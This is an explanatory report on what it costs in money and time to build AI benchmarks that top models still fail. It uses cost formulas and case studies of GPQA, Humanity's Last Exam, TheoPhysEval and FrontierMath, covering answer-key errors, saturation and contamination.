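# The time and cost of building AI evaluations at frontier difficulty

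## What it takes to build an evaluation that the best models still fail

An AI evaluation, also called a benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each task in the set is called an item. Some evaluations contain thousands of multiple-choice questions, while others contain a few dozen programming projects that would each take a person days. AI developers quote the scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. Developers also cite low scores as evidence that a model cannot yet do something dangerous.

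An evaluation has frontier difficulty when the strongest models of the day fail most of its items. Few people can write or check such items, and the items do not stay hard for long. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI survey, models now take months to master evaluations that were supposed to challenge them for years.

### Why hard evaluations wear out

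A benchmark can separate two models only if its questions are neither too easy nor too hard for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the relation between ability and score as an S-curve, which is flat at both ends. A bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, or whatever guessing yields (25% on questions with four options), and a very good model and a still better one both score close to 100%. Scores rise with ability only on the slope in between, and models improve so quickly that they spend little time there.

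An evaluation is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Its useful life is the time from its release to its saturation or withdrawal. This depends partly on headroom, which is how far the hardest items lie beyond what current models can do.

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers usually build a harder one. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When scores on it bunched together, other researchers built MMLU-Pro. According to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, they ran eight models on every question and removed the 5,886 that most of the models got right. Then they added harder questions and raised the number of answer options from four to ten. BIG-Bench is a collection of 204 language tasks by hundreds of authors. In less than a year, models had begun to beat the average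 human score on most of its tasks, so researchers cut it down to 23 difficult ones to make BIG-Bench Hard. By early 2025 the top models had nearly perfect scores on that too, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced all 23 tasks.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is among 60 text-based evaluations. For each evaluation, they divided the gap between the first and fifth highest scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when the gap is large relative to it. By this index, 29 of the 60 evaluations showed high or very high saturation.

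That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues computed the standard error. To stop very large evaluations from dominating, they treated an evaluation with n items as if it had only √n. For an evaluation with 400 items, a top score of 90% and a fifth-place score of 86%, the index is 0.86 with 20 effective items and 0.05 with all 400. When they checked their results using the full item count, the ranking of the evaluations was almost unchanged, but only 18% stayed in the same band of saturation. The ranking is therefore probably sound, but the "nearly half" figure is uncertain. The index also rises when the top models have similar low scores. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a better model can end it.

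### From the idea to the first scores

Builders first decide what to measure and how to score it. A mistake here affects every item, but they can test the idea cheaply. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, suggested on its podcast that builders give a sample task to a current model before building anything, and publish a small, hard sample early to see whether models solve it.

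The builder then has to find experts who know some part of a subject better than the strongest model does, and that group presumably shrinks as models improve. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, rank expert judgement as the best form of human evaluation but say it is too costly and slow for continuous use.

Each expert drafts items and their answers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives a good standard for these drafts: two specialists should independently agree on whether an attempt passes. Anthropic also recommends including a reference solution, a worked answer that passes the scoring, to prove that the item can be solved.

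The builder next runs current models on the drafts and discards the ones they solve. This is cheap, so it makes sense to do it before paying a reviewer, but it raises the share of defective items, because models fail items with wrong answer keys as well as hard ones. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 50 of 1,000 drafts are defective and models fail all 50, along with 190 of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps 240 drafts, and 21% of those are defective, up from 5%. This is consistent with Anthropic's experience that when a strong model fails a task on all 100 attempts, the task is usually broken.

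So most of the validation work comes after the filter. Validation means checking that an item is correct, unambiguous, fairly scored and as hard as intended. Typically a second expert solves the item and suggests changes, the writer revises it, and another expert tries the new version. Errors still get through. Stanford HAI cites a review that found rates of invalid questions ranging from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Models can now do some of the checking. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, they help find flaws in prompts and tests that were once too costly to look for at scale.

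Some builders also pay for human baselines, in which qualified people attempt the same items and their success and time are recorded. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, hired programmers and timed them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Longer items cost more to baseline. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, estimates that for 50 tasks of 32 hours each, two baselines per task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of the tasks themselves.

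Scoring needs a verifier, a program that checks submitted answers automatically, for example by comparing a letter with the answer key or running tests on a piece of code. Simple faults in a verifier can make an evaluation look harder than it is. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research results. The scoring had, for example, rejected 96.12 where the key had 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%, so most of the apparent headroom had come from the evaluation setup.

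The builder must also decide who may see the items before the first full run. One risk is contamination, the presence of an evaluation's items or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, on a set of software bugs, models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them. The standard defence is a private set, items that the builder withholds from the public and ideally from model developers too. A private set guards against leaks, but it doesn't keep an evaluation difficult as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private evaluations, though their sample had only four private ones.

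In the first runs, each model attempts each item, preferably several times because results vary. Before the scores can be used, staff must read the records of failed attempts to see whether the model or the verifier was wrong.

More people can speed up some of this work. Writers can draft separate items at the same time, and reviews and baselines can be divided the same way. Engineers can build the verifier while the experts are still writing, provided the answer format is settled. But the slowest stage limits the pace of the whole project. Burnham said of one Epoch AI project that mathematicians could contribute problems in parallel almost without limit, then corrected himself because he reviews every problem.

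Each item has to be written, reviewed and baselined in that order, because money spent on a baseline is wasted if reviewers later rewrite the item. A 32-hour baseline takes four eight-hour days no matter how many people the builder hires. The builder also has to choose what to measure before doing anything else, and can't start the full run until the set is finished. Extra staff don't shorten the choice or the run by much.

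### Two formulas for cost and lead time

A simple account of the cost looks like this:

Cost = F + N × (w + r + b) / s

F is the fixed cost of design, management, software and anything else that does not depend on the number of items. N is the number of accepted items. The costs of writing, reviewing and baselining one draft are w, r and b, and s is the share of drafts that survive into the finished evaluation. Dividing by s accounts for the cost of discarded drafts. If a quarter of drafts survive, the builder pays for four drafts to get one item.

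Lead time is the calendar time from the decision to build an evaluation to the first usable scores:

Lead time = S + N / q

Here S is the time the serial steps take, and q is throughput, the number of accepted items per week. Throughput equals the number of drafts the team can process per week times the survival rate s, so s appears in both formulas.

In an invented example, a builder wants 100 items. Fixed costs are $200,000, and each draft costs $2,000, of which $1,000 is for writing, $600 for review and $400 for a baseline. The serial steps take 12 weeks, and the team processes 20 drafts a week.

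| Invented example | Half of drafts survive | One draft in ten survives |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts needed | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total cost | $600,000 | $2,200,000 |
| Accepted items per week | 10 | 2 |
| Lead time | 22 weeks | 62 weeks |

If one draft in ten survives, doubling the team would cut the lead time to 37 weeks at about the same cost, provided the extra experts are available and charge no more. The formula includes a baseline for every draft. Paying for baselines only on accepted items saves $360,000 in the right-hand column.

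Using fewer items saves time and money but makes scores less precise. On 100 independent items, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so modest differences between models are hard to detect.

The formulas also treat s as constant, but it changes if a stronger model comes out during the build. The new model solves more of the incoming drafts, and it may solve items that the team accepted months earlier and must now replace. Longer builds run into more such releases, so delays lead to further delays. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that evaluations risk saturating before their builders finish them. Burnham at Epoch AI is less troubled, and argues that even a set which models solve completely on the day of release is worth having, because it quantifies what had been an impression.

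### Starting near zero

The common advice is to launch with scores as low as possible. El Filali and Bedar consider an evaluation already dead if the top model scores 80% at launch, and they recommend a starting accuracy between 0.1% and 10% for the strongest models. They also cite Ofir Press, a co-creator of the software evaluation SWE-bench, who talks of aiming for "-200%", meaning items so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero. The reasoning is that the further the items are beyond current models' abilities, the longer the evaluation should stay useful.

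While every model scores zero, on the flat bottom of the S-curve, an evaluation gives no information about which model is better or whether any is improving. In the formula of Akhtar and colleagues, five scores of zero even produce the maximum saturation index, just as five perfect scores would. Scores can stay near zero for years, as they did on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's GPT models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, so their scores showed almost none of the progress made during the years that produced ChatGPT. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, trained on the puzzles' public training set, scored 75.7%.

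Partial credit recovers some of the signal lost when every model fails. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) requires models to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy. None of the nine models fully solved a task, but the best passed 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks, a score that can show improvement. Another remedy is to mix in easier items so that part of the set always distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones, though those items also cost money and will saturate first.

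A low starting score can also be partly due to luck in how the items were selected. The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, imagines a builder who tests a model on a pool of draft items, keeps the 30% that it gets wrong and launches with a score of 0%. If those failures were pure bad luck, a new model of the same ability would score 70%. shash42 grants that some items really are harder than others, but any luck in the filter makes later scores climb faster than ability does. Builders can reduce the luck by running each draft many times and keeping only those that the model never solves. Those drafts are also the most likely to be broken, which raises the cost of expert review.

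## Expert science questions: GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and TheoPhysEval

A science question is cheap to score if its answer is a letter or a number, but it is expensive to find someone who knows the answer and someone else who can confirm it. GPQA had specialists write questions and test them on one another. Humanity's Last Exam offered prizes for questions that the models of the time couldn't answer correctly. For TheoPhysEval, in 2026, a group of theoretical physicists collected calculations from their colleagues' research and kept even the ones that models could solve.

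### GPQA: questions tested on people

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") at the end of 2023. It is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. "Google-proof" means that clever people from outside the field get most of the questions wrong even with a search engine. Published scores usually cover only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, these are the most challenging in the set.

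GPQA measured the difficulty of its questions by testing people rather than models. Greg Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that many experts reviewed each question. He said they also tried questions from other fields, and that physicists, for example, found the chemistry questions really hard. People with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts with full web access got 34%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

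Testing questions on both groups helps catch wrong answer keys. Suppose a chemist writes a question and marks B as correct when the answer is C. The physicists will probably miss it, so it will look hard. But the other chemists will tend to choose C, which lets the builders see that the key may be wrong. The builders want questions that chemists get right and physicists get wrong, and a question with a wrong key usually fails the first requirement.

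LabIndex, a third-party catalogue of evaluations, lists expert accuracy as 74% on GPQA, after discounting clear mistakes identified later, and 81.3% on GPQA Diamond. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid.

Recent scores are higher than that estimate implies. Eight percent of 198 is about 16 questions. A model that knew everything would answer the other 182 correctly and might guess four of the invalid ones, for a score of 94%. Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The scores alone don't show why. Fewer questions may be invalid than Epoch AI thought, or the flawed ones may still have one option that looks best. Models may also have learned the answers in training, including the wrong ones, since the questions have been in circulation for three years.

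GPQA cost about $100,000 by an outsider's account, a price that shocked many academics at the time. It was useful for roughly two years, and Burnham puts its saturation in the winter of 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived during that period, starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Some supposedly hard mathematics evaluations saturated as soon as o1 came out. GPQA scores also jumped, but they could still go higher.

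Burnham credits the effort that went into the questions. The subject matter probably helped too. Graduate chemistry questions require specialist facts as well as reasoning, so a model that had suddenly become much better at reasoning could still lack the necessary knowledge. In school-competition mathematics, the necessary facts fit into a textbook, and better reasoning supplied most of what models lacked. The builders also hadn't picked the questions to defeat a particular model. Some questions were presumably within reach early on and others were not, so scores had room to rise gradually. Readers could compare each score with the two human results.

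GPQA Diamond no longer clearly separates the top models. Vals AI, another independent tester, keeps its *GPQA Diamond* page as an archive because it no longer runs the questions on new models. As of September 2026, the top three models on its list are 0.75 percentage points apart, or one or two questions out of 198.

### Humanity's Last Exam: prizes for stumping the models

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has said that he got the idea for a harder test from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests such as MMLU were too easy. The Center built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with the data company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues describe how they built it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025).

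Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions through an open call with a prize pool of $500,000. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. According to Scale AI, they came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and most were active researchers or professors. The organisers first tried each question on leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 reached human review. Two rounds of review cut these to the final 2,500.

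Going by those figures, 19% of attempts got past the models and 19% of those passed review, so fewer than 4% of attempts survived both stages. At that rate, commissioning questions for a fixed fee per draft would be prohibitively expensive. Prizes shifted most of the cost of failed drafts to the contributors, who were not paid for them.

The organisers built Humanity's Last Exam quickly. Reuters reported on the preparations on 16 September 2024, according to the references of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the organisers released the exam about four months later, in January 2025. They then offered a bounty for reports of errors until 21 March and settled the final set on 3 April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. The full lead time was somewhat longer than these dates imply, because planning began before the Reuters report.

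Reviewers also worked quickly, spending only three to five minutes on each question. At that pace, one pass through 13,000 questions takes between 650 and 1,100 hours. At an hour per question, which is not long for a research-level problem in an unfamiliar part of one's field, a pass would have taken 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would have cost $1.3 million, more than twice the prize pool.

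### Why the filter collects wrong answers

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of defective ones, as in the earlier example of 1,000 drafts. If models fail every defective draft, that share becomes:

d / (d + (1 − d) × f)

Here d is the share of drafts that are defective and f is the share of sound drafts that the models fail. The effect depends heavily on f, which falls as models improve. The table shows the effect for an assumed d of 3%.

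| Sound drafts that models fail | Defective share after the filter |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 16% | 16% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 61% |

HLE's own filter let through about 19% of attempts, which corresponds to the row with 16%. On these assumptions, if 3% of drafts are careless or mistaken, they make up about a sixth of what reaches the reviewers. This estimate is rough because some of the 70,000 attempts were probably new versions of the same question, and models sometimes agree with a wrong answer key by luck.

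Prizes may have made the problem worse, because they give contributors a reason to keep rewording a question until the models fail to solve it. Making the question vaguer works as well as making it deeper. Honest contributors can do this without noticing, because they take the models' failure as a sign that the question has become hard enough.

Careful reviewers could have removed most of the defects by checking every answer in full, but the schedule allowed only a few minutes per answer, which was not enough time.

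### How many of HLE's answers are wrong

Every audit has found many bad questions, but the estimates differ. In their own checks, Phan and colleagues put the disputed share at 15.4% for the whole exam and 18% for biology, chemistry and health. Staff at FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, checked the biology and chemistry answers using human review and an AI-assisted search of the published literature. They judged about 29% wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The gap between 18% and 29% is probably due partly to different standards, since an answer that some published papers contradict may count as "misleading" even if its author could defend it.

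*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which is mainly about the quality of models' reasoning in physics, started with HLE's 228 physics and physics-related questions and dropped those that had images, were multiple-choice or only tested recall. It examined the remaining 99 closely and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Sampling error alone means the true rate for such questions could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. Some other questions were too loosely stated to have a single answer, including three set in imaginary universes with incomplete rules.

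The largest audit comes from Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. Outside specialists first judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several models made eight attempts each. In-house experts then weighed both sets of results and passed a question only if they saw no problem with its wording or answer. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For the flawed questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and a third group chose between them or merged them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were labelled uncertain.

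The 73% includes questions that Zhai and colleagues lacked the expertise to judge, so it isn't an error rate. Their list of possible defects also includes unnecessary steps in the worked solution, which don't affect a model's score. Their test results give a better estimate of how much of the exam was wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If all of the overall gain came from those questions, and both comparisons used the same pool, they make up roughly a sixth to a third of the exam. The results of the smaller audits fall within that range.

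The Alibaba figures may overstate the gain, because models helped to find the errors and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but an expert who sees a model's confident answer may lean towards it.

Experts also disagree about which questions are broken. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions from HLE and three other physics sets on which the automatic grader had rejected a model's answer, and decided whether the question, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (29%). For 13 of HLE's questions, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the model. The error rate an audit finds therefore depends partly on who reviews the questions, and a builder who pays for one reviewer per question should expect that a second would disagree with many of the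 verdicts.

Other evaluations have had faults like HLE's. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath, its mathematics evaluation, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

### From 8% to 74%

OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% in the original paper, the highest score among the models tested on the full exam. OpenAI's o3-mini, tested only on the questions without images, scored 13.4%. Phan and colleagues thought that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, and at least one did. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists the company's own system at 53.0% on 29 December 2025.

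*Nature* received its version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper in May 2025, accepted it in November and published it on 28 January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Peer review took longer than building the exam, and by publication the top score was more than six times o1's.

Scores then seemed to stall. Seven systems on Zoom's list, dated December 2025 to April 2026, scored between 52.1% and 54.7%. On 2,500 questions, the standard error of one such score is about one point, so these scores barely distinguish the systems. Higher scores were still possible despite the exam's wrong answer keys, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. Scores also depend a good deal on test conditions. Artificial Analysis, which leaves out the questions with images and tests on the other 2,158, lists the earlier Claude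 Fable 5 at 55.5%.

If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong and models never match a wrong key, the highest possible score is about 85%, roughly ten points above Claude Fable 5.2's score. If FutureHouse's 29% error rate for biology and chemistry applied to the whole exam, the highest possible score would be 71%, which Claude Fable 5.2 has already exceeded. So that rate can't apply to every subject unless models are matching some wrong keys. A model with web access might do so by finding a published copy of the answers.

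The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. It may have less noise than the original, but it hasn't restored much difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to Artificial Analysis's October 2026 announcement of its Intelligence Index v5. Cleaning an old evaluation tends to raise scores, because models were already giving some correct answers that the answer key marked wrong.

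### TheoPhysEval: no filter at all

The 50 problems in TheoPhysEval are calculations typical of ordinary theoretical physics papers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of in their own areas, and 32 of the paper's 35 authors contributed. Each problem had to relate to current research and have a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the published literature. The organisers also asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon. They did not reject problems that models could solve, because they wanted the set to represent real research.

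These conditions ruled out many possible problems. The organisers also told contributors that they should publish any important new result rather than save it for the benchmark. Some contributors used unpublished calculations from their notes, but more often they changed a problem from one of their recent papers enough to give it a new answer. One problem, for example, is based on a paper about how information escapes from a kind of black hole in five dimensions, and the solver must calculate a related quantity in four. Suvrat Raju, an author of both that paper and the benchmark's, needed about a day to adapt the old calculation. He and his colleagues estimate that before modern AI agents, only a few experts could have solved the problem, and that those experts would have needed several days.

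Many of the answers were formulas, which are hard to mark because one expression can take many equivalent forms. The organisers therefore added numerical values to each problem so that the answer became a number or a short list of numbers. They included values for irrelevant quantities too, to avoid revealing which ones mattered. They did not have a language model judge whether two formulas match because this would have introduced errors of its own.

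The team ran five agents, each a model with software that lets it write and run code, once with web access and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The set was therefore saturated for the leading models on the day it appeared, though by Burnham's argument the result was still worth having. Each agent had only one run, so the three-problem gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be luck. The set does separate weaker models from the leaders, and Chandra and colleagues hope developers will use it for that. But the problems are now public and at least one solution has since appeared in print, so contamination will make later scores harder to interpret.

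Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, yet the agents mostly managed without web access to look them up. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. If so, when a contributor writes a question by altering a published calculation, the models have already memorised the method, even though the new answer was not in their training data.

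GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have failed several other problems. The team took these back to the experts who wrote them, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case the corrected solution agreed with the model's. If "several" means three or more, at least 6% of the 50 original solutions were wrong, even though the experts were specialists working on variations of their own research. The 3% error rate assumed in the table above may therefore be too low.

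If the organisers had filtered the problems as HLE's organisers did, keeping only those that GPT-6 Astra appeared to fail, they would have been left with the several problems with wrong solutions and one more. That one asks for an equation that generates a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that its solution involves some play on the wording. The best model would have scored 0% on the filtered set, but hardly any of that apparent headroom would have been real.

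Comparing an expert's answers with a strong model's is an easy way to find errors, provided that someone then takes the disagreements back to the expert. It can't find a mistake that the model and the expert share, and such mistakes are more likely here because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems. After the final runs, an automated check also found two prompts that didn't fully specify their conventions, and the team widened the answer key to allow for the conventions the agents had chosen.

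### What the money and time bought

| | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | TheoPhysEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | At most about $500, computed from an outsider's figure | $200 in prizes, computed from the disclosed pool | Roughly a day of a specialist's time, on the builders' estimate |
| Defects | About 8% possibly invalid | 15% to 29%, depending on audit and subject | Several wrong solutions, which the experts corrected; two ambiguous prompts |
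| Useful life | About two years | 22 months so far, with a top score of 74% | None for the best models |

The cost row understates what HLE cost. The $200 figure leaves out staff, reviewers and computing, as well as the unpaid work of everyone whose question didn't win anything. It also counts the bad questions. If the prize money is divided among only the 668 questions that Zhai and colleagues passed unchanged, it comes to about $750 each. The GPQA figure is too high because it divides the cost of the whole set by the 198 Diamond questions alone.

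HLE was built quickly for its size, with 2,500 questions in about four months. Much of that speed came from shallow review, and outside auditors were still doing the more thorough review over a year after the release. TheoPhysEval's last round of testing and the writing were faster still, taking less than six weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, and the paper with its results followed in October.

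The effect of each method on useful life is harder to judge, because the three evaluations faced different models. GPQA might not have lasted two years if its builders had released it in 2026. HLE's filter did make scores start near zero and climb for a long time, despite the many wrong answer keys. TheoPhysEval had no such filter, and each problem needed only about a day of an expert's time, which by October 2026 was no longer enough. GPT-6 Astra solved the problems for an average of $2.33 each. If the best model fails one problem in 50, a builder would have to collect 5,000 problems to get 100 that it fails. At a day each, that is about 20 years of work for one physicist, not counting the time to check the answers.

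## FrontierMath: commissioning research-level mathematics problems

TheoPhysEval consists mostly of calculations that physicists adapted from their own research. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI paid mathematicians to invent new problems, most of which take a specialist hours or days to solve. It released the first results in November 2024, finished the main set of 300 problems (Tiers 1–3) in February 2025 and added 50 harder ones (Tier 4) that summer. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

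### Answers that a program can check

More than 60 mathematicians contributed, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) required each problem to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check. Mathematicians usually judge one another's work by reading proofs, but that would take expert time for every attempt by every model. FrontierMath therefore checks only the final answer, which may be a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. The model can run code while it works, and it submits a short Python function that returns its answer to the verifier.

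FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns as much credit as a solution. Epoch AI therefore asked for answers so large or complicated that a solver who hadn't done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing them. Contributors seem to have applied this rule unevenly. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a blog post from early 2025, one contributor called the rule a critical constraint and said that another contributor, Daniel Litt, had not fully taken it in.

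The same post argues that problems with numerical answers tend to need less creativity than problems that ask for a proof. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath in OpenAI's own tests, yet the public version kept failing a Hungarian school-competition problem about a grasshopper. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, replied that OpenAI got its high score by letting the model reason for far longer than public users can, so the public version's failures don't show what the model could do with that much reasoning time. But Glazer had also wrongly expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the Olympiad after it scored 25% on FrontierMath.

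Expert reviewers checked each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then tested six leading models on the 119 problems it had by late October 2024. None solved more than 2%, or two problems. Terence Tao, a 2006 Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems and thought that, without an expert in the area, the best hope of solving them was a graduate student in a related field working with an AI model and algebra software.

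After the announcement, the set grew from 180 problems on 26 November 2024 to 300 on 28 February 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*. That is 120 new problems in about 13 weeks, or roughly nine a week.

Epoch AI also paid for a rough human baseline. It offered each participant $150, plus $10,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*. About 40 strong students and experts took part, so the payments came to roughly $16,000. They worked in eight teams on 23 problems for four and a half hours. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team, while o4-mini, a later OpenAI model, solved 22%, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* A team of five had about one person-hour per problem, far less than the problems were designed to take. The contest therefore measured what good mathematicians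 can do under time pressure, often outside their own fields.

### Tier 4: $7,500 for a problem that o4-mini can't solve

By April 2025, o4-mini could solve about 20% of the main set. OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems, and Glazer turned to writing them with a smaller group of specialists. Writers earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini failed to solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. They signed a nondisclosure agreement and discussed the problems only on the messaging app Signal, because email might end up in a model's training data.

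Progress was slow, so Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend in May. It covered their travel and expected each of them to arrive with a problem based on a technique from their own research. They worked in small groups to make the problems harder for current models. Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting, gave a model a problem he considered suitable for a PhD. The model read the relevant literature, practised on a simpler version and solved the original in about ten minutes.

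Over the two-day weekend, thirty people produced ten problems that o4-mini could not solve. That is 60 person-days of work, or six per problem, not counting what they had prepared at home.

Bartosz Naskręcki, a Polish mathematician who contributed to the tier, described his problem to Research in Poland (2025) as "my buried scientific work". His solution fills 13 dense pages. He thought that even a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month to find an approach to one of these problems. His account doesn't include the hours he spent, but a researcher who turns an unpublished result into a problem gives up that result as well as the time spent writing.

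Epoch AI completed the 50 problems on 30 June 2025 and kept 48 of them private. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that the best model scored about 5% that July. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that most leading models scored zero and that o4-mini scored 6.3%, or three problems out of 48, which is less than one problem above QbitAI's figure.

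### Estimating the cost

According to the blog post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, contributors to the main set received about $300 to $1,000 per problem. No budget was published, so an outsider estimated the total at $400,000 to $2 million from Epoch AI's job advertisements. The advertisements offered a project lead $200,000 a year for about seven months, which the outsider rounded down to $100,000. They also mentioned a base rate of $2,000 a month for full-time contributors and a target of about 1,000 problems.

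Epoch AI produced 300 problems in the main set. The table repeats the estimate with that number and leaves every other assumption alone.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Pay per problem | $300 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Full-time contributors, for three months | None | 10 | 60 |
| Overhead | None | 30% | 50% |
| Outsider's total, 1,000 problems | $400,000 | $858,000 | $2.19 million |
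| Recomputed total, 300 problems | $190,000 | $403,000 | $1.14 million |
| Recomputed cost per problem | $630 | $1,340 | $3,800 |

The totals fall by about half although the number of problems falls by 70%, because the lead and the full-time contributors cost the same either way. The high case is doubtful because it treats all 60 contributors as full-time, and many were professors with other jobs. But if the advertised 1,000 problems were drafts, and Epoch AI paid for those it rejected, the original totals would be more accurate.

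The estimate also leaves out Tier 4, whose 50 problems at $7,500 each come to $375,000. That is more than the direct payments for all 300 earlier problems, even at the top rate. Adding it gives a total of about $570,000 to $1.5 million for all 350 problems, or $1,600 to $4,300 each.

Several other costs are missing, including travel to Berkeley, the human baseline, computing and the rewards Epoch AI offered for error reports. The overhead in the middle and high cases may partly cover reviewers' fees and verifier engineering. The largest omission may be the complete re-examination of the problems in 2026.

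### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems of the main set and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except for about 50 solutions that Epoch AI withheld. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI was therefore the only AI developer with access to any of the solutions.

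Few people knew this when FrontierMath came out. Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement but didn't receive permission until shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. OpenAI's marketing compared o3's score of 25.2% with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper the same day o3 was announced, but didn't explain the ownership and access until January, after complaints.

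Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying, and some might have refused to help an AI company improve its models. One contributor, however, said there had been obvious signs of an industry sponsor from the start. Critics also pointed out that OpenAI had only promised verbally not to train on the problems, and that it could benefit without training on them. A developer with hard problems and reliable answers can test many experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. One commenter thought this advantage was small, since OpenAI could have hired its own mathematicians with little delay.

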